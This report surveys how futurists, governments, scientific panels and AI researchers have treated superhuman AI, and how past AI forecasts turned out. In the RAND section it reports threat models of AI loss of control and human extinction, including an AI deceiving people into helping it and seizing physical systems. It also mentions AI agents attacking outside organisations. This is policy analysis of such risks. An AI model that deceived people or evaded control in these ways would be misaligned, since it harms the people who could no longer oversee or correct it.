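A wild card is meant to make planners less complacent. After writing their main scenarios, they consider a list of shocks, such as a pandemic or an asteroid strike, and ask which plans would survive each one. Done properly, this can reveal weaknesses in the plans that the main scenarios don't.

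Calling superhuman AI a wild card can also be a way to mention it without thinking about it. Suppose a study of employment in 2040 has four scenarios, based on high or low migration and high or low economic growth, and a box near the end lists superhuman AI as a wild card. If machines could do every job, all four projections would be wrong. But the authors leave the projections alone because the subject is in the box, which also lets them say afterwards that they considered it.

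A low probability does not justify setting superhuman AI aside. If it has a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and would make a pension plan worthless, the expected loss is the same as from a certain 5 per cent shortfall, which no pension manager would ignore. Calling the event remote also fixes its probability before anyone has estimated it. A planner may reject the dates that AI researchers give in surveys, but needs a reason for treating the event as remote.

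### Journals and societies

The field acquired its main institutions around the time of Kahn and Wiener's book. Edward Cornish founded the World Future Society in 1966, and the journals *Futures* and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* followed in 1968 and 1969.

Much of the field's attention then went to other subjects. *Has Futurism Failed?*, by Rejeski and Olson, describes arguments in the 1970s over population, pollution and the limits to growth, and popular interest in the coming "information society". It places the high point of the American futures movement in 1980, when a World Future Society assembly set an attendance record that later meetings never broke. Congress closed the futures group in its research service in the early 1980s and its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Vinge's papers of 1983 and 1993 therefore reached a shrinking profession. By the mid-2000s,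 according to an estimate Rejeski and Olson quote, writers were publishing about half as much on the future as in the mid-1970s.

Foresight journals did discuss the singularity. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published Modis's milestones and his criticism of Kurzweil. In 2011 it published a survey by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence. Most of them expected human-level AI within the coming decades, but they disagreed strongly about the timing and order of particular milestones. In 2015 *Futures* published Miles Brundage's "Taking Superintelligence Seriously", an article on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

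These articles came from a business forecaster, AI researchers and people who study catastrophic risks. Editors of futures journals were willing to publish on the subject, but the articles may not have affected the scenarios that consultants wrote for banks or city councils. The World Future Society gave the idea a wider audience in 2006, when its magazine *The Futurist* published an article by Kurzweil on the merging of human and machine intelligence.

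John Smart, an American futurist, tried to make accelerating change a subject in its own right. He founded the Acceleration Studies Foundation and organised conferences on it at Stanford from 2003 to 2005. Smart draws an analogy with biology, where identical twins have different fingerprints because chance affects the details, but pass through the same stages of growth at about the same ages. He argues that history also combines unpredictable details with predictable stages, and that the rise of machine intelligence is one of the stages. If so, a forecaster could expect it without knowing which country or company would develop it first.

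Smart can't show that a trend is part of a fixed sequence rather than a detail that could have turned out differently. Biologists know the stages of growth from watching many embryos, but he has only one technological civilisation to observe, and it has not reached the stage in question.

### Slaughter and the critical futurists

Some futurists knew the singularity literature and rejected its whole approach. Richard Slaughter, who helped develop critical futures studies in Australia, objects to treating the future as a technical destiny that people can only await or adapt to. In his view, such forecasts make decisions by companies, investors and governments look like the natural course of events, and assume that people want more powerful technology.

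Slaughter distinguishes several depths of futures work. The shallowest, "pop futurism", presents striking technologies and asks when they will arrive. Deeper work examines the assumptions behind a forecast, including who made it and whose interests it serves. He has also used a four-part scheme from the American writer Ken Wilber, which covers people's inner lives, their behaviour, their shared culture, and their social and technical systems. Kurzweil's curves concern only the last. Applying the scheme to superhuman AI would also mean asking what work means to people, which cultures would welcome such machines, and what would happen to those that didn't.

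Slaughter is also concerned with physical limits. He expects damage to the climate and ecosystems to dominate the century, and regards visions of unlimited technical progress as a distraction from that damage.

Slaughter's first objection, that people should choose their future, follows from principles the profession had held since the 1960s. In his summary of the Commission's aims in Daedalus, Bell warned that preoccupation with a single picture of the future "may foreclose alternative paths that might be socially desirable". The objection works well against Kurzweil, who presents acceleration as a law, but has less force against conditional arguments such as Chalmers's, which allows for a decision to stop. Someone can agree that people should choose whether to build superhuman machines and still want to know what would happen if they built such machines.

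Vinge's point about competition between countries is the most direct reply to Slaughter. Their disagreement here is about politics, and settling it would take evidence about whether rivals can agree to stop and keep to the agreement. Neither a curve of computer performance nor a critique of the forecaster's values provides that evidence.

### The Millennium Project

The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists that began work in 1996, has gone furthest in treating AGI as something to plan for. Its director, Jerome Glenn, led a study of work and technology to 2050, which produced three scenarios in 2019. The first describes a mixture of progress and trouble, the second describes political and economic turmoil, and the third describes a world in which people no longer need jobs and can decide what to do with their lives. The study distinguishes between narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.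 A panel also estimated world unemployment if technology kept accelerating and economic systems stayed the same, and its average estimate for 2050 was 24 per cent.

Here advanced AI affects the main results instead of appearing only in a text box. An unemployment rate of 24 per cent is still a cautious estimate for a world with AGI, since a machine that could do nearly every job at low cost might leave far more people without work. The panel may have expected AGI to come late or to spread slowly.

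Glenn's group then turned to governance. It asked 55 experts 22 questions about how countries could manage the change from narrow AI to AGI, and used their answers to design possible rules and institutions. In 2025 Glenn chaired a panel that reported on the subject to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The panel included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It warned that AGI could arrive within the decade and recommended a special session of the General Assembly, a global observatory to track progress, a system for certifying AGI as safe, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needed an agency for AGI.

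The report has no legal force, because the Council is an advisory group of former office-holders. It also adds little evidence about when AGI will arrive, but the case for acting early depends more on how long treaties take to negotiate. If a treaty takes ten years and AGI has even a modest chance of arriving in that time, governments that wait for certainty will start too late.

### Playing out the future

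A drawback of written scenarios is that one writer decides how everyone behaves. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) reviews other ways to explore AI's future, including novels, expert surveys, workshops and games. He found plenty of fiction about advanced AI but knew of no participatory workshops on its long-term future, only on nearer-term subjects such as self-driving cars. Video games had already explored that future, including a modification of the strategy game *Civilization V* in which a player can win by building a superintelligence but risks destroying humanity if it is unsafe.

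The Millennium Project was using its 2050 scenarios in national workshops around the time Avin first wrote, so the gap may have been smaller than he thought. Professional futurists and people who study catastrophic risk may also have been paying little attention to each other.

Avin argued for realistic role-plays that used technical data and brought experts together with other people. This led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players act as leaders of governments and AI companies. They decide what to research and whether to cooperate, and facilitators work out the consequences. In a later paper based on 43 games played over four years, Avin and his colleagues reported that races between players were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

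These results are evidence of how people respond to pressure, which trend lines and surveys leave out, but they are weaker evidence about AI itself. The designers decide which technologies are possible and how one leads to another, so if superhuman AI arrives quickly in the game, that reflects their assumptions. Players also know that nobody will die if they take a reckless gamble, so real leaders might be more careful.

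### Singularity studies in Japan

In Japan, some people have tried to found a separate discipline. The Japan Society of Singularity Studies, whose president is the social informatician Kento Sasano, began publishing parts of a textbook online in 2024. Its subjects include the ethics of AI, communication between people and machines, and how to redesign social systems as AI develops. The discipline aims to shape a desirable future as well as predict what will happen, which makes it similar to ordinary futures studies.

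The new discipline does not yet have settled theories, research methods or courses. Most of the evidence for it comes from the society itself. That evidence shows that some people in Japan want such a field, but not that universities have accepted it.

### How strong is the evidence of neglect?

A review of the first century of futures studies, published in 2024 after the World Futures Studies Federation's fiftieth-anniversary conference, gives a good idea of where the singularity stood in the academic field. It covers schools of thought, institutions, journals and methods since the 1910s, and lists AGI and the singularity near the end among topics for future research, alongside climate change, energy and foresight for small firms. The review gives Kurzweil's date of 2045 but does not discuss Good or Vinge. It describes "current AGI techniques" as useful for short-term prediction, which suggests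 its author uses AGI to mean AI in general.

This is fair evidence that superhuman intelligence was not central to how the discipline understood its own history. Kahn and Wiener's lists support a narrower claim with more certainty, because they are complete and none of their 100 innovations or eight variations includes a superhuman machine. Even so, the book's separate list and its passage on computers show that they were aware of the possibility.

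The Commission as a whole is harder to judge, because its 1967 volume was a progress report by people who had not tried to agree and who expected to publish more. A subject missing from one member's paper could have come up in another's, or in a later working group.

The record for the profession as a whole is even less complete. Consultants write many scenarios for private clients who never publish them. The journals are public, but to show that they ignored the idea before 2000, someone would have to search every volume for several terms. Good wrote of "ultraintelligent machines", and most people did not use "singularity" in this sense until after Vinge. Articles in both journals and the Millennium Project's work show that the profession has not completely neglected the idea since 2000.

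## How governments, international bodies and scientific panels treated it

Officials publish more of their foresight work than consultants do and usually attach advice to it, so their views on superhuman AI are easier to trace. But some have described a singularity without saying whether they expected one, and others have proposed building AGI as fast as possible without estimating when it could arrive.

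### Improving people before machines

In December 2001 the National Science Foundation and the US Department of Commerce held a workshop on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). They looked 10 to 20 years ahead, and their predictions included fast connections between human brains and machines, and robots that would work on principles compatible with human goals. They recommended making this research a national priority.

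One of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence was a close link between people and computers. Roco and Bainbridge described something similar, but as a way to make workers, soldiers and patients more capable. A European Commission expert group was more cautious. In its 2004 report, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann preferred "engineering for the mind", such as better tools and surroundings, to engineering of the mind. The two groups were mainly arguing about what governments should fund, and neither focused on an intelligence explosion.

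### The singularity reaches Congress

Roco had also divided the development of nanotechnology into four stages, from passive materials such as transparent sunscreen to the design of individual molecules between 2015 and 2020. The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007), a 20-page study by the economist Joseph Kennedy, repeated these stages and added a possible fifth, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)".

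Kennedy listed three assumptions behind predictions of a singularity: that competition and demand for goods keep pushing technology forward, that computers begin to make discoveries too complex for people, and that technology can solve most of today's problems, including scarcity and disease. He cited Kurzweil but took no position, writing "whether or not one believes in the Singularity."

Kennedy justified the fifth stage by writing that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where the growth rate becomes almost infinite. That is true of a hyperbola but not of an exponential. The date of 2020 was also poorly supported, since it was only the year Roco's timetable ended. Elsewhere in the study, Kennedy noted that some futurists expected life to become radically different around the middle of the century.

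He had a better argument for expecting daily life to change slowly even if science sped up. Firms took more than a decade to go from replacing typewriters to reorganising their supply chains around the internet, because new technology often requires people to change how they work. A similar delay could hold back the effects of superhuman AI, at least until machines could do the reorganising themselves.

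Kennedy also answered Bill Joy, the former chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, who had warned in 2000 that AI might eventually surpass people and not act solely in their interest. Kennedy thought Joy was far more likely to be right about where technology was going than about its evil effects. He argued that technology's benefits had always vastly outweighed its dangers, and that society had eventually found ways to manage even the worst of them.

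That record consists of technologies less intelligent than the people who managed them, so it is weak evidence about one at least as intelligent as they are. Kennedy also expected people to remove relatively quickly any product that caused severe harm. This is reasonable for a toxic sunscreen, but Joy worried that people might no longer be able to remove the machines.

Kennedy's advice covered ordinary products. He wanted more research on the health effects of tiny particles, clear labels and disclosure of safety tests, and he opposed rules that would delay the technology as a whole. He observed that there was "relatively little serious debate" among policymakers about long-term threats to humanity's existence, but he did not call for more.

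The study shows that the idea of the singularity had reached congressional staff, but Congress itself took no position on it. Kennedy wrote the study for Jim Saxton, the senior Republican on a committee that then had a Democratic majority.

### AI researchers at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading AI researchers in 2008. According to AAAI, the panel was to consider the nature and timing of possible AI successes, including machines that surpass human intelligence in various ways. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

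Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panelists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. The two co-chairs gave no dates or probabilities in this interim report and did not explain the panel's reasons in detail. They contrasted AI with genetic engineering, which was advancing so fast in 1975 that biologists had paused some experiments. AI, they said, had progressed gracefully, and many AI researchers found the pace disappointing.

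The panel nonetheless wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish several kinds, so that they could assess the likelihood and risks of each. Forethought's classification and the recent estimates of returns to research effort are examples of such research.

The panel also suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. This fits awkwardly with the previous suggestion. The panelists could consistently think an intelligence explosion unlikely and still want to study it, but if they could not yet say exactly what one was, their reassurance rested on general impressions of the field.

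The 2009 report gives the panel's "overall" view, so readers cannot tell whether two panelists dissented or ten. Michie's 1973 survey, by contrast, counted the people on each side.

The panel was specific about nearer problems. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about particular people over a long period and then secretly acted against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case but recommended working on defences before one appeared. The panel was thus willing to prepare for some harms not yet seen, if it could picture how they would happen.

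### Washington and Stanford in 2016

The Asilomar panel led to a permanent project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Horvitz and his wife Mary endowed at Stanford in 2014. A panel chaired by the computer scientist Peter Stone wrote its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), which considered how AI might affect eight parts of life in a typical North American city, including transport and health care. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, because nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to soon. It advised governments to acquire more technical expertise in AI and to support research on AI's social effects.

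A month later the Obama administration published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council's technology committee described Good's chain of self-improving machines and agreed with what it saw as the consensus of industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes the committee's conclusion that concerns about such machines "should have little impact on current policy".

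The committee argued that in the near to medium term the government should do almost the same things whether or not fears of superhuman machine intelligence were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and invest in research on longer-term ones. The committee also wanted officials to track AI's progress and ask experts which milestones would show that a major advance was close.

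This works only if the methods that make present systems safe also help with superhuman ones, and if there is enough time to change course after the milestones appear. The second condition is easy to meet if AGI is decades away. If AGI could come within five years, a government might need to negotiate treaties or set up inspections at once, and its best policy would depend heavily on whether the fears were justified.

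The committee was also more confident about the date than AI researchers were. When AI Impacts asked researchers about fixed dates the same year, they typically gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. The committee's "at least decades" leaves out this chance of early arrival, which matters most for deciding whether to prepare.

In December 2016 the White House followed up with *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. Its economists expected machines to match and then exceed people on more and more tasks, according to the White House summary, and called for aggressive action to help workers who lost out. They described a gradual advance from task to task, with gains and losses of the kind that labour economists already study.

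### Successive editions of Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies, has published *Global Trends* roughly every four years since 1997. Over the three most recent editions, the report covered advanced AI more extensively and described it as more dangerous.

| Published | Looks ahead to | Main role of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
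| December 2012 | 2030 | Automation and robotics change manufacturing; AI is not among eight "black swans" |
| January 2017 | 2035 | Automation and AI may displace workers faster than economies can adjust |
| March 2021 | 2040 | "Runaway AI" appears in a list of possible existential risks |

In 2012 the council's "black swans", events that could cause great disruption, included a severe pandemic, the collapse of the European Union and a solar storm. By 2021 it had listed runaway AI with engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It described such risks as hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but thought identifying them in advance might make countries more resilient.

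The 2021 edition also has five scenarios for 2040, none of them built around superhuman AI. One describes a global catastrophe, but the cause is a food crisis brought on by environmental damage. The council acknowledged the danger of runaway AI in one passage and worked out the politics and economics of 2040 without it, much as professional futurists treated wild cards in their reports.

There has been no later edition to compare. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she was closing the group that wrote the series. Her office said the draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda.

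*Global Strategic Trends*, a similar series from the British Ministry of Defence, said in 2007 that a chip wired directly to the brain could exist by 2035. The 2014 edition predicted that robots would be as common in 2045 as computers were in 2014. Like the American forecasts of the time, these describe machines that assist people or take over particular jobs.

The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) examined why earlier forecasts had failed. Its *What we got wrong* includes a 2005 timeline by British Telecom's futurologists, who expected AI entities to sit in parliament and teach children by 2015 and to win a Nobel Prize in the 2020s. The institute treated this as wishful thinking and concluded that technologies are easier to predict than people's responses to them.

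The conclusion applies well to AI members of parliament, since voters and lawmakers would have to allow them. It is less useful for judging whether machines could acquire the necessary abilities. EUISS stated that translation would always need a human, because computers lack humour, context and cultural awareness. It offered no more evidence for this forecast of machine abilities than British Telecom had for its timeline.

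The institute also pointed out that some forecasts fail because people act on them. Engineers repaired computer systems before 2000, so the predicted crashes did not happen, and governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If governments stopped a dangerous AI from being built, the officials who had warned about it would seem to have been wrong.

### Britain takes up AGI

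The British government wrote in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. It did not say when it expected AGI, and a government can take such a risk seriously even if it thinks the harm is quite unlikely.

Two years later, the Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one, AI falls short of expectations, while in another, "Advanced AI on a knife edge", one system may have become so generally capable that nobody can test it across all its uses.

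The scenario treats the very capable system as much more than a wild card, because the system affects jobs, politics and public trust throughout. The Office for Science did not give any scenario a probability. Its accompanying paper said that many experts considered an existential threat from AI very unlikely, but that the evidence was insufficient to rule one out. That is a much lower bar for taking a speculative risk seriously than the American committee set in 2016, when it asked whether the evidence was strong enough to change policy.

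At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration stating that the most advanced AI had the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also agreed to support a regular scientific assessment, which became the International AI Safety Report.

### A range from plateau to acceleration

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises evidence and leaves policy recommendations to governments. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

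An assessment that many governments support describes several paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example if companies run short of data or energy. It could continue at its recent pace, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. This last possibility is the start of Good's argument. The assessment does not estimate how likely each path is, and it reports that experts disagree about whether people will lose control of AI.

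The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, covered the same period in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026). It described four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considered all four plausible. It compared them using scales the OECD had published in 2025, which rate AI from one to five in nine areas, including language, problem solving, social interaction and handling objects. Level five means roughly the full range of human ability. The OECD had placed the leading systems of the time at about level two or three in most areas.

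Rating each ability on a separate scale avoids some of the trouble with defining AGI. A system could reach level five in language and level two in handling objects, and readers could see why one person would call it general and another would not. But the scales stop at the human level, so they cannot show how far a machine has surpassed people, and the OECD's scenarios contain little about superintelligence itself.

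A forecast that ranges from stagnation to explosive progress is almost impossible to prove wrong, so whatever happens by 2030 will not show how well the forecasters did. The range can still change plans, because a ministry that has prepared only for steady progress learns from it that scientists from many countries do not consider this a safe assumption. The ministry must then decide how much to spend on preparing for fast progress, which depends on a probability that the experts did not give.

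Bengio's group described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. They may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but the danger may already have arrived if they wait for firm evidence. The White House committee had assumed in 2016 that there was plenty of time, and so avoided the dilemma.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel must publish a yearly summary of the evidence without prescribing policy, much as the International AI Safety Report does, but its authority comes from the UN, to which nearly every country belongs. American opposition is a practical weakness because most leading AI companies are American and hold much of the evidence the panel would need.

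### AI researchers reconsider

Another AAAI presidential panel published a report in March 2025 that lists AGI as one of 17 topics, alongside subjects such as reasoning, hardware and AI agents (AAAI, 2025). The 2009 panel had dealt with superhuman machines under public concerns and science fiction.

The researchers still doubted that a breakthrough was imminent. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76 per cent of the 475 people AAAI surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. They saw limitations in planning, memory, causal reasoning and learning from new experience.

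This AAAI survey question asked whether scaling current approaches would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive. A respondent who thought scaling would fail could still expect somebody to invent a better approach within a few years. Answers also depend on what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only months old when AAAI published the results, and some respondents may have considered them a new method while others considered them a form of scaling. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers rejected scaling as a route to AGI in early 2025, but much weaker evidence about when they expected AGI.

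About 70 per cent of respondents also opposed halting AGI research until it was fully safe. Some may have thought a halt unnecessary because they doubted the current route to AGI.

### AGI as a security problem

National security analysts have been less hesitant than other officials to study AGI. They routinely plan for events they do not expect, such as a nuclear attack, so they can consider AGI without first agreeing that it is coming.

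In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is stricter than most and close to superintelligence. The commission gave no date, but in recommending a race it assumed that such systems were feasible soon enough for a race to matter, which is the point that most of this debate is about.

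RAND has been more systematic. Its 1964 Delphi study had dropped a question about machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, but by 2025 several of its researchers were working on AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd considered what AGI could do:

- give one country a decisive new weapon;
- change the balance of power more gradually, for example through economic growth;
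- help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction;
- act on its own in ways that threaten people;
- make countries more likely to attack one another during the race to build it.

Mitre and Predd argued that a strategy should work across all five problems, because a measure that helps with one can make another worse. For instance, racing to get a decisive weapon might increase the risk of war with a rival that fears being left behind. They did not predict a year by which AGI would arrive.

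In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues, another RAND group, tried to construct ways AI could kill every human using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They found this immensely difficult, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely spread, but they could not rule it out. To cause extinction, an AI would have to have it as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep running without human maintenance.

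Their list gives officials specific things to watch, such as whether AI systems could maintain their own power supply and hardware. But they were trying to think like a machine more capable than themselves, so their difficulty in finding a plan offers limited reassurance.

Governments have also begun to hold such exercises. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a research institute. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The office's involvement shows that people near the centre of the Canadian government considered the subject worth their time, but it does not commit the government to any of the scenarios.

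### A central bank's chart and a president's date

In June 2025, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plotted several possible futures for American output per person. In the one they took most seriously, AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth for a decade. This leaves output per person a few per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, a difference barely visible on a chart covering more than a century.

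Wynne and Derr's article also charted two singularity scenarios. In the benign one, machines surpass human intelligence and output rises sharply. In the other, the machines cause human extinction and output falls to zero. Many readers shared the chart as a sign that the Federal Reserve was planning for the end of the world. But the article expressed Wynne and Derr's own views, and they had written that there was little evidence for giving either extreme much weight.

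The chart still differs from earlier economic assessments. In 2016, White House economists discussed automation in terms of jobs and skills, whereas Wynne and Derr plotted unlimited growth and extinction on the same axes as an ordinary productivity forecast. Their chart shows that readers can learn little from an ordinary forecast about the outcomes that would matter most.

In a speech on the EU budget in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and now expected this "already next year". When researchers asked for her evidence, the Commission's answer included statements by the heads of AI companies.

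Her prediction is easier to defend than a forecast of AGI, because AI could approach human reasoning on many problems and still be unable to do most jobs. But it adds almost no evidence about timing. The Commission had no model or survey of its own to support the date, so anyone who had already read the company leaders' statements would be counting the same opinions twice if they treated her prediction as separate evidence.

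### The language of autumn 2026

American officials began to use the word "superintelligence" prominently in September 2026. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The United States said both sides had agreed to the name. According to Reuters and the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune, China said it valued Washington's use of the term but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

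The difference in names had no obvious effect on what the governments had agreed to do. An incident-reporting channel would be useful if an AI agent broke into another country's computers, and agents far below superhuman intelligence had already attacked outside organisations that summer. China and the United States could therefore both accept the channel without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

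Four days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

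Banks and drug companies have had internal controls and outside auditors for decades, and the same measures would suit a company whose AI never became superhuman. Their adoption is therefore weak evidence that the signatories expect superintelligence by any particular date. Some signatories do expect it soon, as their statements elsewhere show. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which suggests that he had not accepted all of Vinge's forecast, including the end of the human era.

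On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". In 2016 the White House had discussed super-intelligent AI in only a few paragraphs and advised officials to give it little influence on policy. By 2026 it had used the term in the names of an accord, a diplomatic dialogue and a government body, but had not published an official estimate of when such a machine might exist.

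## How past forecasts turned out

People who doubt that superhuman AI is near often point out that others predicted it before and were wrong. Checking this requires deciding what each old prediction claimed and by when, then comparing it with what happened. Vinge's 1993 forecast shows how much judgement this takes.

### Was Vinge wrong?

Vinge's 1993 forecast placed the arrival of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, so nobody can call it wrong until the end of 2030. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive, already lists it as incorrect because the first sentence of his abstract says "within thirty years", and that period ended in 2023 without superhuman intelligence.

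Vinge also made two versions of the claim. In the abstract, he wrote that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", but in the body of the paper he predicted that it would be created. If a company knew how to build such a machine in 2029 but its government forbade it, the first version would be true and the second false.

Vinge also did not say how surprised he would be by a miss. It would count heavily against him if he gave the window a 90 per cent chance, but would be unremarkable if he gave it 60 per cent.

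Some predictions come partly true. Vinge wrote that if no singularity was coming, people might see signs such as computer hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s. The rapid rise in processor clock speeds ended in about 2005, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing. This could count for or against a singularity, depending on whether clock speed or total computing power is measured.

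EUISS concluded that the vast majority of predictions are partly right and partly wrong, but people mostly remember the extremes. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few successes, while skeptics list a few disasters. Such examples can be accurate without showing how often forecasts succeed.

### Simon, Minsky and the first wave

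The most famous failed forecasts came from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their sources to read them in context. The table includes two predictions by Good.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
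| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be able, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | No such machines in 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" | Minsky died in 2016, before this happened |
| 1962 | Good | An explosive development in science, led by machines, in 1978 | Did not happen |
| 1967 | Minsky | "Within a generation", the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | Not solved by the late 1990s |
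| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take 10 years | None by 2004 |

Minsky's 1961 forecast can hardly be wrong, because he wrote "may". He was more definite in 1967, when he also expected that few "compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

In the same passage as his 1960 forecast, Simon said that people would still have work, in the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level machines in mind. Simon was still wrong about what machines would be able to do, since in 1980 no machine could do most jobs at any price.

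Marvin Minsky may never have made one well-known prediction attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying so and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

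Optimism about AI faded soon afterwards. An American committee had reported in 1966 that useful machine translation was not in prospect, and the government cancelled funding for it. In Britain, the critical Lighthill report of 1973 led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. When Michie surveyed researchers in 1972, only 27 per cent expected adult-level machines within 20 years, while 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50. No such machine had appeared by 2022, so the last group was right.

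Researchers also became wary of giving dates. John McCarthy reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 he said it would take between 5 and 500 years, and that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned colleagues against exaggeration and introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared.

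The excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did one narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser's collection of forecasts contains only three individual dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all extrapolated from computing power.

Several founders of the field made overly optimistic predictions about AI for about 15 years, and most of their successors stopped making such predictions. This weakens the argument that experts have been wrongly predicting AI for 75 years, which some participants in the 2022 tournament used to justify late dates.

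Some people at the time also had good reasons for doubt. Muehlhauser judges that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a 1965 report for RAND, was largely right about the weaknesses of the period's AI methods. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested that recognising patterns might require a different kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. Today's neural networks fit that description well. Because they differ from the programs Dreyfus criticised, sceptics of present systems need separate arguments.

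### A study of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions rather than choosing famous examples. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the year with a 50 per cent chance if the forecaster gave one, and the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. If someone predicted only superintelligence or partial AI, he used that date unadjusted.

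"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" tested two popular theories about AI predictions. One is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. This theory failed, since only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespans could be estimated chose a date within five years of their expected death. The other is that AI is always predicted to be about 20 years away. This theory had some support, since 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

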